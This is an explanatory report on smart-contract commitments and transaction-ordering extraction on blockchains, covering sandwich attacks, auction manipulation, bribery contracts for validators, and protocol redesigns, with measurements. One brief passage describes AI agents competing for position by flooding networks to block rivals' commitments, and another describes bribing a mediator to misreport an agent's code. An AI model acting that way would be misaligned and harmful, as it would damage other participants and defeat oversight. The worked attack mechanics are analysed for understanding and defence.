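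The problem is much harder with more players or hidden moves. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach turn any logic circuit into a three-player game in which the leader's cuts set the inputs to true or false. The leader gets the higher payoff only if some setting makes the output true. Finding the best contract is therefore at least as hard as finding such a setting, for which no efficient general method is known. Landis and Schwartzbach adapt the argument to resilience, and show that the problem is even harder when the number of players is unlimited.

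The difficulty is greater for designers, who have to rule out every harmful contract, than for attackers, who need to find only one. Landis and Schwartzbach also show that a game that is resilient when a given number of players can commit is resilient when fewer can. If a mechanism is resilient when every player has a contract, designers therefore don't need to repeat the test for smaller groups.

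### A threat to leave an exchange

*Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (Hajjar, 2024) describes how the users of a mechanism could turn a contract against those who set its rules. A decentralized exchange relies on liquidity providers, who deposit the currencies that others trade and receive fees in return. The exchange's governance, usually a vote of token holders, can take a share of those fees.

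Hajjar's contract, Grim Forker, pools the providers' deposits. In every block, it checks whether governance's share exceeds a set limit and whether the pool holds more than half of the exchange's reserves. If so, it creates a copy of the exchange without the charge, moves the pool there and locks it in for a time. Governance then does best to stay within the limit, unless it cares mainly about short-term income. Providers who expect governance to back down give up almost nothing by joining, because their money earns the same returns and they can withdraw it until the contract triggers.

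Without the contract, their threat to leave is weak. In Hajjar's model, some traders always use the larger exchange to save on transaction costs, so a provider who leaves without the others loses business. Recent events at Uniswap, a large decentralized exchange, fit this. *[Temp Check] Activate v4 Protocol Fees*, a proposal on its governance forum, reports that the 25 largest version 3 pools on Ethereum kept 98.5% of their deposits after governance began taking a share.

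The proposal was to extend the charge to version 4. The Defiant's *Uniswap Floats Turning On Protocol Fees for v4 Pools* quotes an objection from Guillaume Lambert, the founder of another trading protocol, that providers would have "nowhere to go" except rival exchanges and copies of Uniswap. Governance went ahead despite the objection. The Defiant's *Uniswap Protocol Revenue Nearly Triples After v4 Fee Switch* reports that about $325,000 a day went towards destroying Uniswap's tokens over the first three days, which benefits the tokens' holders. No contract bound the providers to leave together, so this shows only that an uncoordinated threat to leave did not stop governance.

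### What an attacker needs

The advantage depends on having the first contract. In the popsicle example, suppose the buyer had it instead. The buyer could commit to buying from vendor 1 if vendor 1 charges 0.01, and otherwise from vendor 2 at any price. Vendor 1 would accept 0.01 rather than sell nothing, and the buyer would keep 0.99.

A third party can also defeat an attack by committing earlier. Suppose player 1 threatens player 2 with an outcome that depends on a later choice by player 3. If player 3 has already committed to a choice that is less harmful to player 2, the threat may fail. Landis and Schwartzbach call player 3's commitment a "threat to the threat", and show that it doesn't work if player 3 commits last.

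Rival attackers can leave everyone worse off. If A and B both deploy the lopsided contract from the start of this section, each contract waits for the other side to commit to cooperate. Neither side does, so both defect and each gets 1. Sun and colleagues expect AI agents to compete for the leader's position, for example by flooding a network with traffic to keep other agents' commitments from reaching the mediator. Outsiders may compete too. *Game Manipulators* (2023) studies outsiders who profit by offering binding contracts to a game's players, and notes that their profits may attract rivals with cheaper offers.

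A threat must also be credible. In the model, a contract can remove any of its owner's moves, but a real contract controls only the assets it holds. Vendor 1 could still sell through another account, so it would have to lock up a deposit that it loses if it breaks its commitment. The contract would then need to detect both a breach by vendor 1 and secret discounts from vendor 2, which could otherwise agree to a price of 1 in public and charge less in private.

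### Have such attacks happened?

The published work describes designs and prototypes, not attacks on live systems. In 2024, Landis and Schwartzbach thought the vendor attack was not yet feasible, partly because most blockchains support too limited a set of instructions. They published the attack so that designers could prepare for it.

Later research on attacks against Ethereum's validators comes closer. In *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism*, Sarenche, Tas and colleagues (2024) show how a single block proposer could use credible threats to make validators support blocks that conflict with the honest record, and they propose a different reward rule as a remedy. In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) built and tested contracts that pay validators to depart from the protocol. Validators don't have to trust the briber,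 because the contract holds the money and pays automatically on proof that they did so.

Landis and Schwartzbach's model treats transaction fees as negligible, and the prototypes support this. At July 2025 prices, each contract cost less than $8 to deploy and a few dollars or less to use. However, Soóki-Tóth and colleagues analyse one of the contracts as a Stackelberg game, in which the briber moves first and the validators respond, and find that the briber would lose money by paying the bribes unless it also profited from the attack in some other way.

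These contracts offer simple payments, whereas the vendor and auction attacks make threats that depend on other people's contracts. Attackers may not need such threats. *Censorship Resistance in On-Chain Auctions* (Fox, Pai and Resnick, 2023) shows that a bidder can pay a block producer to leave out rival bids.

### Committing at the same time

Binding contracts don't have to favour whoever commits first. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025), all players commit together. Each submits a deposit and a reaction function, which specifies an action for every combination of the others' actions. A central contract then looks for a set of actions consistent with all the functions and carries it out.

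In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit the function "do what the other does". Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both consistent outcomes, and the model assumes that the players get mutual cooperation, which they both prefer. Neither can gain by submitting a different function. A player who copies the other also never cooperates with a defector, and so gets at least 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

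The same approach works when several players decide how much to invest in something that benefits everyone. Suppose four players can each invest up to 10 units, and each commits to the average of the others' investments, rounded down. All four can then invest 10. If one insists on investing nothing, the others can't stay at 10, because the average of 0, 10 and 10 rounds down to 6. By the same rule, they would then have to drop to 4, 2, 1 and finally 0, leaving the free rider with nothing to benefit from.

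Reaction functions depend only on what the other players do, not on the text of their contracts, so a player can't use one to demand that others deploy a particular contract. But some sets of functions have no consistent outcome, like the two shops that each promised to undercut the other. Gudmundsson and Hougaard avoid this by focusing on functions where a player never invests less because others invest more. Such functions always have a consistent outcome. When there are several, as in both examples, the central contract also needs a rule for choosing the one that everybody prefers.

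## What can the party that orders the submissions take from the others?

The party that collects the submissions can profit from acting last, because it can read them all, simulate the result and then add its own. With side contracts, the advantage instead goes to whoever commits first.

A bidder who wins a second-price auction with a bid of $100 and is charged $99 can't tell whether a rival bid $99 or the auctioneer added a fake bid. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) uses this example to study auctioneers who talk to each bidder privately. In its model, bidders learn only whether they won and what they owe. A deviation from the rules is "safe" if each bidder could have seen the same thing under the rules with some other set of rival bids. An auction is "credible" if no safe deviation earns the auctioneer more, on average, than following the rules.

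A second-price auction is not credible. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

Their main result is that an auction that maximizes the seller's expected revenue can have any two of the properties below, but not all three.

| | One round of sealed bids | Bidding one's true value is always best | Credible |
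|---|---|---|---|
| **Second-price** | yes | yes | no |
| **First-price** | yes | no | yes |
| **Ascending** | no | yes | yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so a fake bid can't raise the price. But bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid.

In an ascending auction, the auctioneer could pretend that a rival is still bidding, but would risk losing the sale. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, which makes 6 the best minimum price, and the second-to-last bidder drops out at 7. The auctioneer can sell for 7, or invent a rival and hold out for 8. The remaining bidder's value lies between 7 and 12, so they will pay 8 with probability 4/5, and holding out earns 6.4 on average, less than the 7 already available. In a sealed-bid auction, the auctioneer can invent a rival bid without this risk, because they have already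 read how much the winner will pay.

The trilemma assumes that bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution, and that only the winner pays. The first-price auction's entry in the table also depends on what the bidders know about the seller. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if the seller has private information about its own costs, even the best first-price auction is no longer credible, while an ascending auction can still work.

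Publishing a mechanism's code prevents the operator from misapplying the rule, but not from adding an input after reading everyone else's. If everyone in an auction announced their bids publicly and simultaneously, the auctioneer would have nothing to misreport. A smart contract comes close to this, since it computes the second-highest bid from a public record. But a validator who sees a pending bid of $100 can enter a bid of $99 from another account before the auction closes, and the contract will then correctly charge the winner $99.

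### Bidding wars for a place in the block

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder et al., 2019) documented this problem on Ethereum and introduced the term "miner extractable value" (MEV). Miners ordered the transactions at the time. Validators replaced them in 2022, and the M now stands for "maximal".

In one example, somebody on a small exchange made a typing error on 15 November 2018 and offered to buy a token called Free Coin at ten times the market rate. Anyone could buy the tokens from another user for about 0.14 ETH and sell them to this person for 0.93 ETH. A bot could do both in a single transaction that would cancel itself if either trade failed, so it risked only the transaction fee.

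Two bots noticed the same opportunity. Only the first of their transactions in the block would succeed, and miners put the highest-paying transactions first, so the bots began to outbid each other. The first bot offered 25 gwei (billionths of an ETH) per unit of computation. Within five seconds the price had reached 134 gwei, and the winner paid a fee of about $5 at that price for a gain of $267. The loser's transaction also went into the block, where it failed but still cost its sender a smaller fee. Both bots kept bidding for another eight seconds, to more than 8,800 gwei, but the miner had used the earlier bids.

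Daian and colleagues found at least $6 million of revenue from trades like this one. Their count covers a few exchanges and only trades that gained in every currency involved. The winning bots kept a median of 65% of the revenue after fees. Over time, most bots came to raise their bids by about the 12.5% minimum. The researchers interpret this as tacit cooperation that left more for the bots and less for the miners.

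A miner could have taken all of a bot's revenue by making the trade itself, and would still have collected fees from the bots that failed. In one block, a pricing error at an exchange let a bot earn 101.6 ETH, when the normal block reward was 3 ETH. Daian and colleagues warned that sums like this could pay for an attack in which miners replace past blocks to capture the trades in them. A flaw in one exchange could therefore endanger every other contract on the same blockchain. Under Ethereum's current rules, an attacker who reversed a finalized block would also lose a very large deposit.

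### A sandwich trade, step by step

Bots can profit from ordinary trades as well as from rare typing errors. Many decentralized exchanges keep a pool of two currencies and set the price by a formula. In a constant-product pool, the product of the two amounts must stay the same after every trade.

A pool that charges no fee holds 100 A and 100 B, so the product of its balances is 10,000. A user sells 10 A. The pool now has 110 A and must keep 10,000/110 = 90.91 B, so the user receives 9.09 B.

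Now suppose a bot sees the pending sale and arranges one trade before it and another after it. This is called a sandwich attack.

| Step | A in pool | B in pool | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | |
| Bot sells 10 A | 110 | 90.91 | 9.09 B |
| User sells 10 A | 120 | 83.33 | 7.58 B |
| Bot sells its 9.09 B | 108.20 | 92.42 | 11.80 A |

The bot gains 1.80 A. The user gets 7.58 B instead of 9.09 B, a loss of about 17%.

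Users can limit the damage by attaching a minimum price, and the exchange cancels the trade if it would pay less. Suppose the user demands at least *m* B. After the bot has sold back all its B, the pool is missing only the *m* B that the user received. It therefore holds 100 − *m* B and 10,000/(100 − *m*) A. The pool's original 100 A and the user's 10 A make 110, and the bot takes whatever is left over:

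bot's profit = 110 − 10,000/(100 − *m*)

With a minimum of 9 B, the profit is at most 0.11 A and the user loses at most 1%. With a minimum of 8 B, the maximum profit rises to 1.30 A. With no minimum, a bot with enough A could take almost all of the 10 A. In practice the bot also pays for two transactions and the exchange's fees, so the user who demanded 9 B is safe if these cost more than 0.11 A.

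The minimum is part of the submission, so the bot can read it. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that sandwich attacks push users to the limit of what they said they would accept. The operator can see from this limit how much it can take, just as it can from the $100 bid in the second-price auction. Users can't just set the limit as tight as possible, because ordinary price movements would then cancel many of their trades.

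*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a case from 10 May 2025 in which a trader exchanged 0.83 ETH for a token called RATO. A bot bought RATO with about 1.59 ETH just before the trade and sold it just afterwards, gaining about $128 before fees. The trader received about 157 million RATO instead of 167 million, a loss of almost 6%.

The bots are exposed too, because they also have to submit transactions that somebody else can read. Sun and colleagues mention a $20 million loss in 2023, from the incident that led to the Peraire-Bueno prosecution in the United States.

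### How much do sandwich bots take?

*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large measurement. It covers trades from July 2023 to June 2026 that should have been harder to attack, either because users sent them privately or because the blockchain limits who can see or reorder them.

| Network | Sandwiches | Bots | Bots' profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
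| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum (private trades) | 30,607 | 7 | $254,566 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monad (from November 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

About 12 million of the Solana attacks took place after January 2025. The daily average on Solana was roughly 26,000 until October 2025 and 20,000 afterwards. On Ethereum, attacks on private trades resumed in August 2025 after a break of several months. They averaged 59 a day and spiked to almost 700 in April 2026. All seven Ethereum bots appear to belong to one operator.

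In a separate count of Ethereum's public trades, Heimbach and colleagues found 1.79 million sandwich attacks over the same three years, with a median profit of around $10. The daily number has dropped sharply since late 2024, partly because there are fewer public trades to attack. Their share of all trades fell from 60% in mid-2023 to less than 20% in mid-2026.

To find sandwiches, the researchers looked for an address that bought something and sold back almost exactly the same amount within a few blocks, with someone else's trade in between. Busy traders sometimes produce this pattern by accident, so the researchers counted only bots that had at least 100 apparent sandwiches, made money on at least 60% of them, and did at least a quarter of their trading in sandwiches.

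This filter makes the count more reliable but leaves out occasional attackers. The data also omit smaller exchanges and every form of MEV other than sandwiches, so the table is not an estimate of total MEV. The table shows the bots' gains, which can be less than users' losses. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) puts users' losses from private-trade sandwiches on Ethereum in November and December 2024 at $409,000 and the attackers' profits at $294,000.

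Heimbach and colleagues find substantially fewer attacks in those two months than the 2,932 in *Sandwiched and Silent*. They attribute part of the gap to outages in the archive of public transactions, which made some public trades look private. The evidence is more consistent for networks built on top of Ethereum, such as Base and Arbitrum, where *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) also found no sustained or economically meaningful sandwiching.

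All these studies measure what bots took, not what they could have taken. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on MEV, attributes the difference to competition, failed attempts, delays and transaction costs. The zeros for Arbitrum and Monad therefore don't prove that their designs are safe. Solana launched in 2020, and the first attack that Heimbach and colleagues observed there was in August 2023.

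### Who can see a trade before it happens?

Heimbach and colleagues found no Ethereum builder whose blocks contained far more than their share of sandwich attacks on private trades. Builders are the specialist companies that usually assemble Ethereum's blocks, and they are obvious suspects in these attacks because they can read the private trades they receive.

A more likely source is services that show users' private trades to selected bots. The bots bid for the right to trade immediately afterwards, and the user gets part of the proceeds. At least 63% of the victims' trades had passed through such a service. Some services disclose only part of the information. One publishes a few details with a scrambled identifier, while another mixes real trades with decoys. A bot that watches both can scramble the second service's identifiers in the same way, and the ones that match the first service's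 are real trades. The data fit this explanation but don't prove that the bots did it.

On Solana, the evidence first pointed to the validators. Until March 2024, half of the attacks took place in blocks from validators with far more than their share of attacks. By the end of the study, that figure had dropped to 2%, and the victims were concentrated among users of a few trading apps. The apps may leak information, or their users may just make trades that are more attractive to attack.

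Others can predict an agent's next submission if its program is regular enough, even if they can't read its code or messages. On Base, a bot anticipated the trades of three accounts without needing to see them. The accounts followed a fixed routine in which one of them sold a similar amount about every two minutes, each time for a different token. They did this more than 230 times, and the bot placed its own trades in the neighbouring blocks.

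### Arbitrage moves prices too

*There Will Be Spam* (2026) lists sandwiching, arbitrage and liquidation as the three most common kinds of MEV. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, and it can be useful. In a liquidation, a bot closes out a loan that no longer has enough collateral.

Suppose A and B trade one for one everywhere else, and nobody sandwiches the user who sells 10 A. The sale leaves the pool with 110 A and 90.91 B, so A is now cheaper there than elsewhere. An arbitrageur can sell 9.09 B to the pool, receive 10 A and gain 0.91. This takes nothing from the user, who has already been paid, and it returns the pool to the market price for the next user. Daian and colleagues note that such pools need constant arbitrage to keep their prices in line with the market.

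The sandwich bot takes part of this gain as well. It leaves the pool closer to the market price, so an arbitrageur who comes afterwards can earn only 0.62. Of the bot's 1.80 profit, about 1.52 comes from the user and 0.29 from the arbitrageur (the figures are rounded).

Arbitrage can take money from the people who deposited in the pool. If the market price of B rises to 1.21 A before anyone trades in the pool, an arbitrageur can buy 9.09 B there for 10 A and sell it elsewhere for 11 A. The gain of 1 A comes from the depositors. Arbitrage can also waste network capacity. *There Will Be Spam* describes bots that send speculative transactions, which check for a price gap only as they run. This happens on networks where fees are low and bots cannot see pending trades.

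We can sort bots by whether they change the amount the user receives. An arbitrageur who trades after the user doesn't change it, while a sandwich bot reduces it. But both need a particular position in the block, so whoever controls the order can charge either of them for it.

### When the mediator is also a player

Sun and colleagues argue that research on cooperative AI often tacitly assumes that a trusted central mediator coordinates the agents. They describe MEV as what happens when the mediator plays strategically. A block producer is such a mediator, because users' transactions are commitments that take effect only once it puts them in a block. Simulation can help agents cooperate, as it does for the ε-grounded FairBot, but here only the mediator can simulate the others.

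In one example, two cars, A and B, meet at a junction and follow random signals from a mediator. One car has to stop, for a payoff of 2. The other goes through, for a payoff of 7 at full speed or 6 with caution. Each car is equally likely to go, so each has an expected payoff of about 4.3. If B pays the mediator 2 to be sent through at full speed, B keeps 5 and A gets 2. A can't prove that anything is wrong, because an honest mediator would give the same signals a third of the time.

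The same problem arises when a mediator vouches for agents that want to keep their code private. An agent could bribe the mediator to misreport its code, and no single participant would have the evidence to expose this. Sun and colleagues don't think a good reputation is enough to keep a mediator honest, citing the antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions. Participants can also cheat by giving the mediator false information.

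The blockchain evidence supports their main point, since bots have taken hundreds of millions of dollars from users of contracts that ran exactly as written. The evidence applies less well to mediators whose rule leaves nothing to gain from reading a submission early. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose B runs the mediator and sees that A has delegated. B's best reply is still to delegate, which gives each of them 2. If A had chosen to cooperate directly, B could have read that and defected to get 3. A pool gives its operator much more opportunity to profit, because each trade changes the price of the next.

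Sun and colleagues propose replacing the trusted mediator with decentralized commitment devices, which use cryptography and many independent computers to make commitments binding. Blockchains are the leading example, but somebody still has to choose the order of transactions in each block, which is how the sandwich attacks happened there.

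## Which changes to transaction ordering reduce extraction, and what do they cost?

A block producer profits from other people's trades because it can read them in advance and their order affects the price. Some redesigns since 2021 have changed what users pay for a place in the block, or who decides what goes into it. Others hide the submissions or make their order irrelevant.

### Burning the fee

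Ethereum's users used to bid for places in a first-price auction, so they had to guess what everybody else was bidding. EIP-1559, a protocol change that took effect in August 2021, replaced most of the bid with a base fee that the network calculates. (EIP stands for Ethereum Improvement Proposal.) A block can hold twice the target amount of computation, and each block changes the fee for the next one:

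new base fee = old base fee × (1 + ⅛ × (computation used − target) / target)

A full block raises the base fee by 12.5%, and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%. Ten full blocks in a row take about two minutes and more than triple the base fee. The network destroys this fee, and the block producer keeps only the tips.

Destroying the base fee prevents producers from offering secret discounts. Suppose the base fee is 10 and a user would pay at most 7. If the producer kept the fee, it could include the user's transaction and refund 4. The user would pay 6 for something worth 7, and the producer would earn 6 from block space that might otherwise go unused. When the network destroys the fee, the producer would lose 4 by giving the same refund.

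Landis and Schwartzbach list three goals that researchers have set for fee rules. Users should do best by bidding honestly, the producer should do best by following the rule, and no group of users should gain from a private deal with the producer. They report Tim Roughgarden's finding that EIP-1559 meets the second and third goals when blocks are large, but not the first. Most of the time, a user only has to decide whether a place in the block is worth the base fee and a small tip. But when demand suddenly surges, more users accept the base fee than the block can hold, and the tips become a first-price auction again.

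Chung and Shi (2021), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, proved that no useful rule can avoid this trade-off when block space is limited. Honest bidding conflicts with preventing deals between the producer and even a single user. Suppose a block has one place left, the base fee is 3, and two users value the place at 5 and 8. Three natural rules all fail:

- **The highest tip wins, and the winner pays it.** The user who values the place at 8 needs to tip only slightly more than 2, so it gains by understating its value.
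- **The highest tip wins, and the winner pays the second-highest tip.** Both users now bid honestly, with tips of 5 and 2. But the producer can pay the losing user to raise its tip to 4.9, and the two can share the extra 2.9.
- **The producer draws a winner at random from those who pay the base fee.** Honesty is again best for each user alone. But the user who values the place at 8 can pay the producer to leave the other one out, which raises that user's expected gain from 2.5 to 5 before the bribe.

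These results assume that users can't bind themselves with contracts like the ones that turned an auction into a lottery, and that the producer cares only about fees. Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden (2023) drop the second assumption in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design with Active Block Producers*. A producer that can make an extra 1.8 by sandwiching a trade prefers that trade with a tip of 1 to an ordinary payment with a tip of 2. They prove that no non-trivial fee rule then gives both users and producers a reason to behave as intended. They take this as a reason to supplement the fee rule, for example with competition among producers, auctions of users' orders, trusted hardware or cryptography.

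*Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (2022) found that after EIP-1559, users waited less and fees varied less within a block, but average fees changed little. The change reduced the block producer's income from fees but not from reordering transactions, and it was not meant to prevent sandwich attacks.

### Selling the right to build the block

Extraction also threatened to concentrate power among validators, because those with the best trading software would earn more and could buy up a growing share of the deposits. MEV-Boost, which the research company Flashbots released for Ethereum's switch to validators in September 2022, lets any validator sell the job of building its block:

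1. Bot operators, known as searchers, find profitable trades and send them to builders along with a payment.
2. Each builder assembles a full block and offers the validator a price for using it.
3. A relay, a server between the two sides, checks the block and shows the validator only the price and a short code that identifies the block.
4. The validator signs the best offer. If it then signed a different block for the same slot, it could lose its deposit.
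5. The relay publishes the contents.

The relay prevents the validator from copying the searchers' trades and the builder from promising a payment it doesn't make. The validator and the builder both have to trust the relay. In the incident behind the Peraire-Bueno prosecution, a validator got a relay to reveal a block's contents too early.

*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues, 2023) found that the system gave small validators access to competitive blocks. But validators did not always receive the full amount that relays had promised, and some relays let through transactions they had promised to filter out.

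Block building has become concentrated. *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (Öz, Sui et al., 2024) reports that MEV-Boost supplied about 90% of Ethereum's blocks, and that three builders made 80% of those between October 2023 and March 2024. *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market* (Yang, Nayak and Zhang, 2024) later put the share of the top two above 85%. Private orders help explain this concentration, because a builder that alone receives orders worth 1 ETH can outbid an otherwise equal rival by up to 1 ETH. People send these orders to builders that already win often, so newcomers get few.

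With so few builders, a handful of companies can delay a transaction. After the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments, many builders and relays began excluding its transactions. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter and colleagues, 2023) attributes 46% of blocks to participants that intended to comply with the sanctions, and finds that the affected transactions took 85% longer on average to enter a block.

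MEV-Boost does not help a user whose trade is sandwiched. The bot still takes 1.80 A from the user, but now has to pass much of it to a builder, which passes much of that to the validator.

### Building the auction into the protocol

EIP-7732 would make the relay unnecessary. Builders would deposit ETH with the protocol and sign their bids. When a validator included a bid in its block, the protocol would take the payment from the builder's deposit, even if the builder never published the transactions. The builder would publish them a few seconds later, and a committee of validators would vote on whether they had arrived in time.

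The builder would still see the transactions and choose their order, so this protects against dishonest relays but not sandwich attacks. It may also give builders a reason to withhold blocks. Suppose a builder bids 0.1 ETH for a block that contains its own arbitrage trade, and before it has to publish, the market moves so that the trade would lose 0.5 ETH. The builder pays the bid either way, so it does best to publish nothing, which also delays everyone else's transactions in the block.

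*The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (2025) estimates from past blocks that builders with eight seconds to decide would have had reason to do this in 0.82% of cases, rising to 6% on volatile days. A penalty would help, but exclusion is a weak one if a builder can return under a new name. Brooks (2026), in *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Test Puts Builder Trust Under Pressure*, warns of such disposable identities as well as withheld transactions.

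As of 5 December 2026, EIP-7732, part of an upgrade called Glamsterdam, is scheduled but not live on Ethereum's main network. *Protocol Cluster Updates* (Corcoran, Wedderburn and Fredrik, 2026) reported in May that developers had tested it from end to end with outside builders and nearly all of the programs that validators run. *EIP-7773* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2024), the official list of changes in the upgrade, gives 6 October 2026 as the upgrade's start date on Sepolia, a test network. *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives 15 December for a second test network, Hoodi. *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (Basis Desk, 2026) gives a tentative date of 26 January for the main network if the Hoodi test goes well.

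### Forcing builders to include transactions

EIP-7805, usually called FOCIL (fork-choice enforced inclusion lists), deals with censorship. According to Ethereum's page on the planned *Hegotá* upgrade, one builder currently decides what goes into each block, and a user whose transaction the builder leaves out can only wait. Under FOCIL, a committee of validators would list transactions that should be included, and the builder would have to honour the lists.

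The proposal sets the committee at 16 members, chosen afresh for each block. Validators vote only for blocks that contain the listed transactions or have no room left for them. Only one member needs to list a transaction. If 90% of all validators refused to list it, the chance that all 16 members refused would be 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. The transaction would therefore have an 81% chance of being listed for the next block and a 97% chance of being listed for at least one of the next two.

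This would also make it harder to rig an auction on the blockchain. A bidder who wanted to keep out rival bids would have to pay every committee member who might list them, not only the block producer. A builder could still keep others out by filling the block with its own transactions, but it would pay the base fee on all of them, and the fee would rise by 12.5% for the next block.

The lists don't specify a trade's position in the block, so a builder could include a listed trade and sandwich it. They also do little for people who send their trades privately, because the committee can't see those trades to list them. DL News' *Ethereum devs lock-in controversial censorship resistance proposal for coming Hegota upgrade* reports that critics expect the change to create new risks for validators.

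Ethereum developers have postponed FOCIL twice. ChainCatcher's *The 171st Ethereum consensus layer core developer meeting* (2025) reports that they removed it from the Glamsterdam upgrade in December 2025. The Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 9* (2026) reports that by April they had chosen it as a main feature of the following upgrade, Hegotá. In September, The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026) still described censorship resistance as part of the plan. On 3 December 2026, the developers agreed to drop FOCIL from Hegotá too.

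This account of the meeting comes from Basis Desk, which publishes AI-written summaries of other outlets' reporting. It says that FOCIL's champions proposed the removal and that all six teams behind Ethereum's execution software supported it, because the design was complex and unready. The developers want to concentrate on signatures that a quantum computer couldn't forge. They are also worried about attacks that AI models have reportedly discovered on today's signatures. A second meeting still has to ratify the decision the following week.

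### First come, first served

On many networks built on top of Ethereum, a single computer called a sequencer decides the order of transactions. Arbitrum's sequencer, which Offchain Labs runs, used to process transactions strictly in order of arrival and never showed pending ones to anyone. Bots couldn't see a trade coming, so they couldn't get in front of it, and Heimbach and colleagues found no sandwiches on Arbitrum in three years.

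Arbitrage continues, though. When the price of B moves elsewhere, the bot whose transaction reaches the sequencer first gets the whole gap between the two prices. Bots therefore spend money on faster connections and send many copies of the same transaction.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) had already documented such a race in conventional markets. It studied two products tracking the same index of US shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. The typical price gap between them lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Traders had spent heavily on speed, but the profit from each gap hardly changed, and the total profit available from this one pair was as large as before, at about $75 million a year.

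In April 2025, Arbitrum replaced strict arrival order with Timeboost, which sells faster access. Every minute, bidders compete for an express lane in a sealed-bid, second-price auction. The winner's transactions go straight to the sequencer's queue, while all others wait 200 milliseconds. The proceeds go to Arbitrum's community treasury rather than toward faster equipment. The winner can't see other people's pending trades, so it can exploit price gaps but can't sandwich those trades.

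*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025) analysed 151,000 of these auctions and 11.5 million express-lane transactions from April to July 2025. Two bidders won more than 90% of the auctions. About 22% of the express-lane transactions failed, which suggests that bots still sent speculative transactions in bulk. Attempts to resell access to the lane collapsed.

Competition also weakened over the four months, and the treasury's income fell with it. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so if the express lane is worth 0.5 ETH to one bidder and the next bid is 0.01 ETH, the winner pays only 0.01 ETH. Bidders also have to trust the auctioneer not to add a fake bid, as in Akbarpour and Li's example.

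### One price for everyone in the batch

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose reducing the value of speed by having an exchange collect orders for a short period, say a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. A trader who is one millisecond faster than a rival benefits only if news arrives in the last millisecond of the period, which happens 1% of the time. Otherwise both orders join the same batch, and the traders compete on price.

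To see the benefit, suppose one user wants to sell 10 A to the pool of 100 A and 100 B, and another wants to sell 10 B. If the pool handles the trades one after the other, the first user gets 9.09 B and the second gets 10.90 A, so whoever chooses the order chooses who gets the better deal. If they trade in the same batch at one price, they can swap with each other, and each gets 10 of the other's asset.

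A sandwich also fails, because the bot would sell and buy back at the same price.

Canidio and Fritsch (2023), in *Batching Trades on Automated Market Makers*, designed a pool along these lines. It gives everybody in the batch the price at which the pool ends up once the batch is complete. The result depends on who else can join. Suppose a user sells 10 A while A and B trade one for one elsewhere:

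- If nobody else joins the batch, the user gets 8.33 B, which is less than the 9.09 B from an ordinary pool.
- If arbitrageurs compete freely, they buy A until the price reaches one for one, and the user gets 10 B.
- If only one arbitrageur can join, it does best to buy about half as much and keep some of the gap for itself. The user gets about 9.1 B.

A builder that could keep rival arbitrageurs out of the batch would therefore recover much of the profit the design was meant to remove.

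CoW Swap is the best-known service that trades in batches. Users sign orders with a minimum price, and an operator runs a competition among professional traders, called solvers, to find the best way of filling a whole set of orders, either by matching them with each other or by trading elsewhere. Users are protected from sandwiches when their orders match each other, but a solver that trades with an ordinary pool has to protect that trade another way, usually by sending it privately to a builder.

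A batch with the highest total gain can be a bad deal for one of its traders. Canidio and Henneke (2024), in *Fair Combinatorial Auction for Blockchain Trade Intents*, suggest using the best offer for each order on its own as that trader's minimum, and rejecting any batch that gives a trader less. This minimum resembles the security level in a folk theorem, but the solvers' offers determine it.

### Hiding the submissions

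Bidders in an auction can hide their bids until the deadline. Each bidder first posts a deposit and a hash that commits it to a bid without revealing the amount. After the deadline, the bidders reveal their bids and the contract checks them against the hashes. A validator can therefore no longer see a bid of $100 and add one of $99. Sun and colleagues note that cryptographic commitments of this kind can get around the negative results on dishonest auctioneers.

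The procedure works less well for trades. A trader who commits at one price can choose not to reveal the trade if the market has since moved, much like the builder who withholds a block. A large enough deposit would discourage this, but it would tie up the trader's money.

Threshold encryption takes the choice away from the trader. A committee holds a key in pieces, so that, for example, any 7 of its 10 members can decrypt a message together but any 6 cannot. The trader encrypts a trade, and the committee decrypts it only after the proposer has fixed its place in the block. *The Road Towards a Distributed Encrypted Mempool on Ethereum* proposes such a system. The proposal's contributors include Shutter Network, which develops this kind of encryption, and MEV Blocker, a service for sending trades privately. Under their plan, validators would commit in advance to include encrypted transactions,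 so the system could work with the present market for blocks. Ethereum itself has no such system, though Gnosis Chain, a smaller network, offers encrypted submission as an option.

But any seven members could decrypt a trade early and pass it to a bot, and nobody could prove it. The sender's address, the time and the size of the message may also reveal a lot. For example, the bot on Base that anticipated three accounts' trades would not have needed to decrypt anything.

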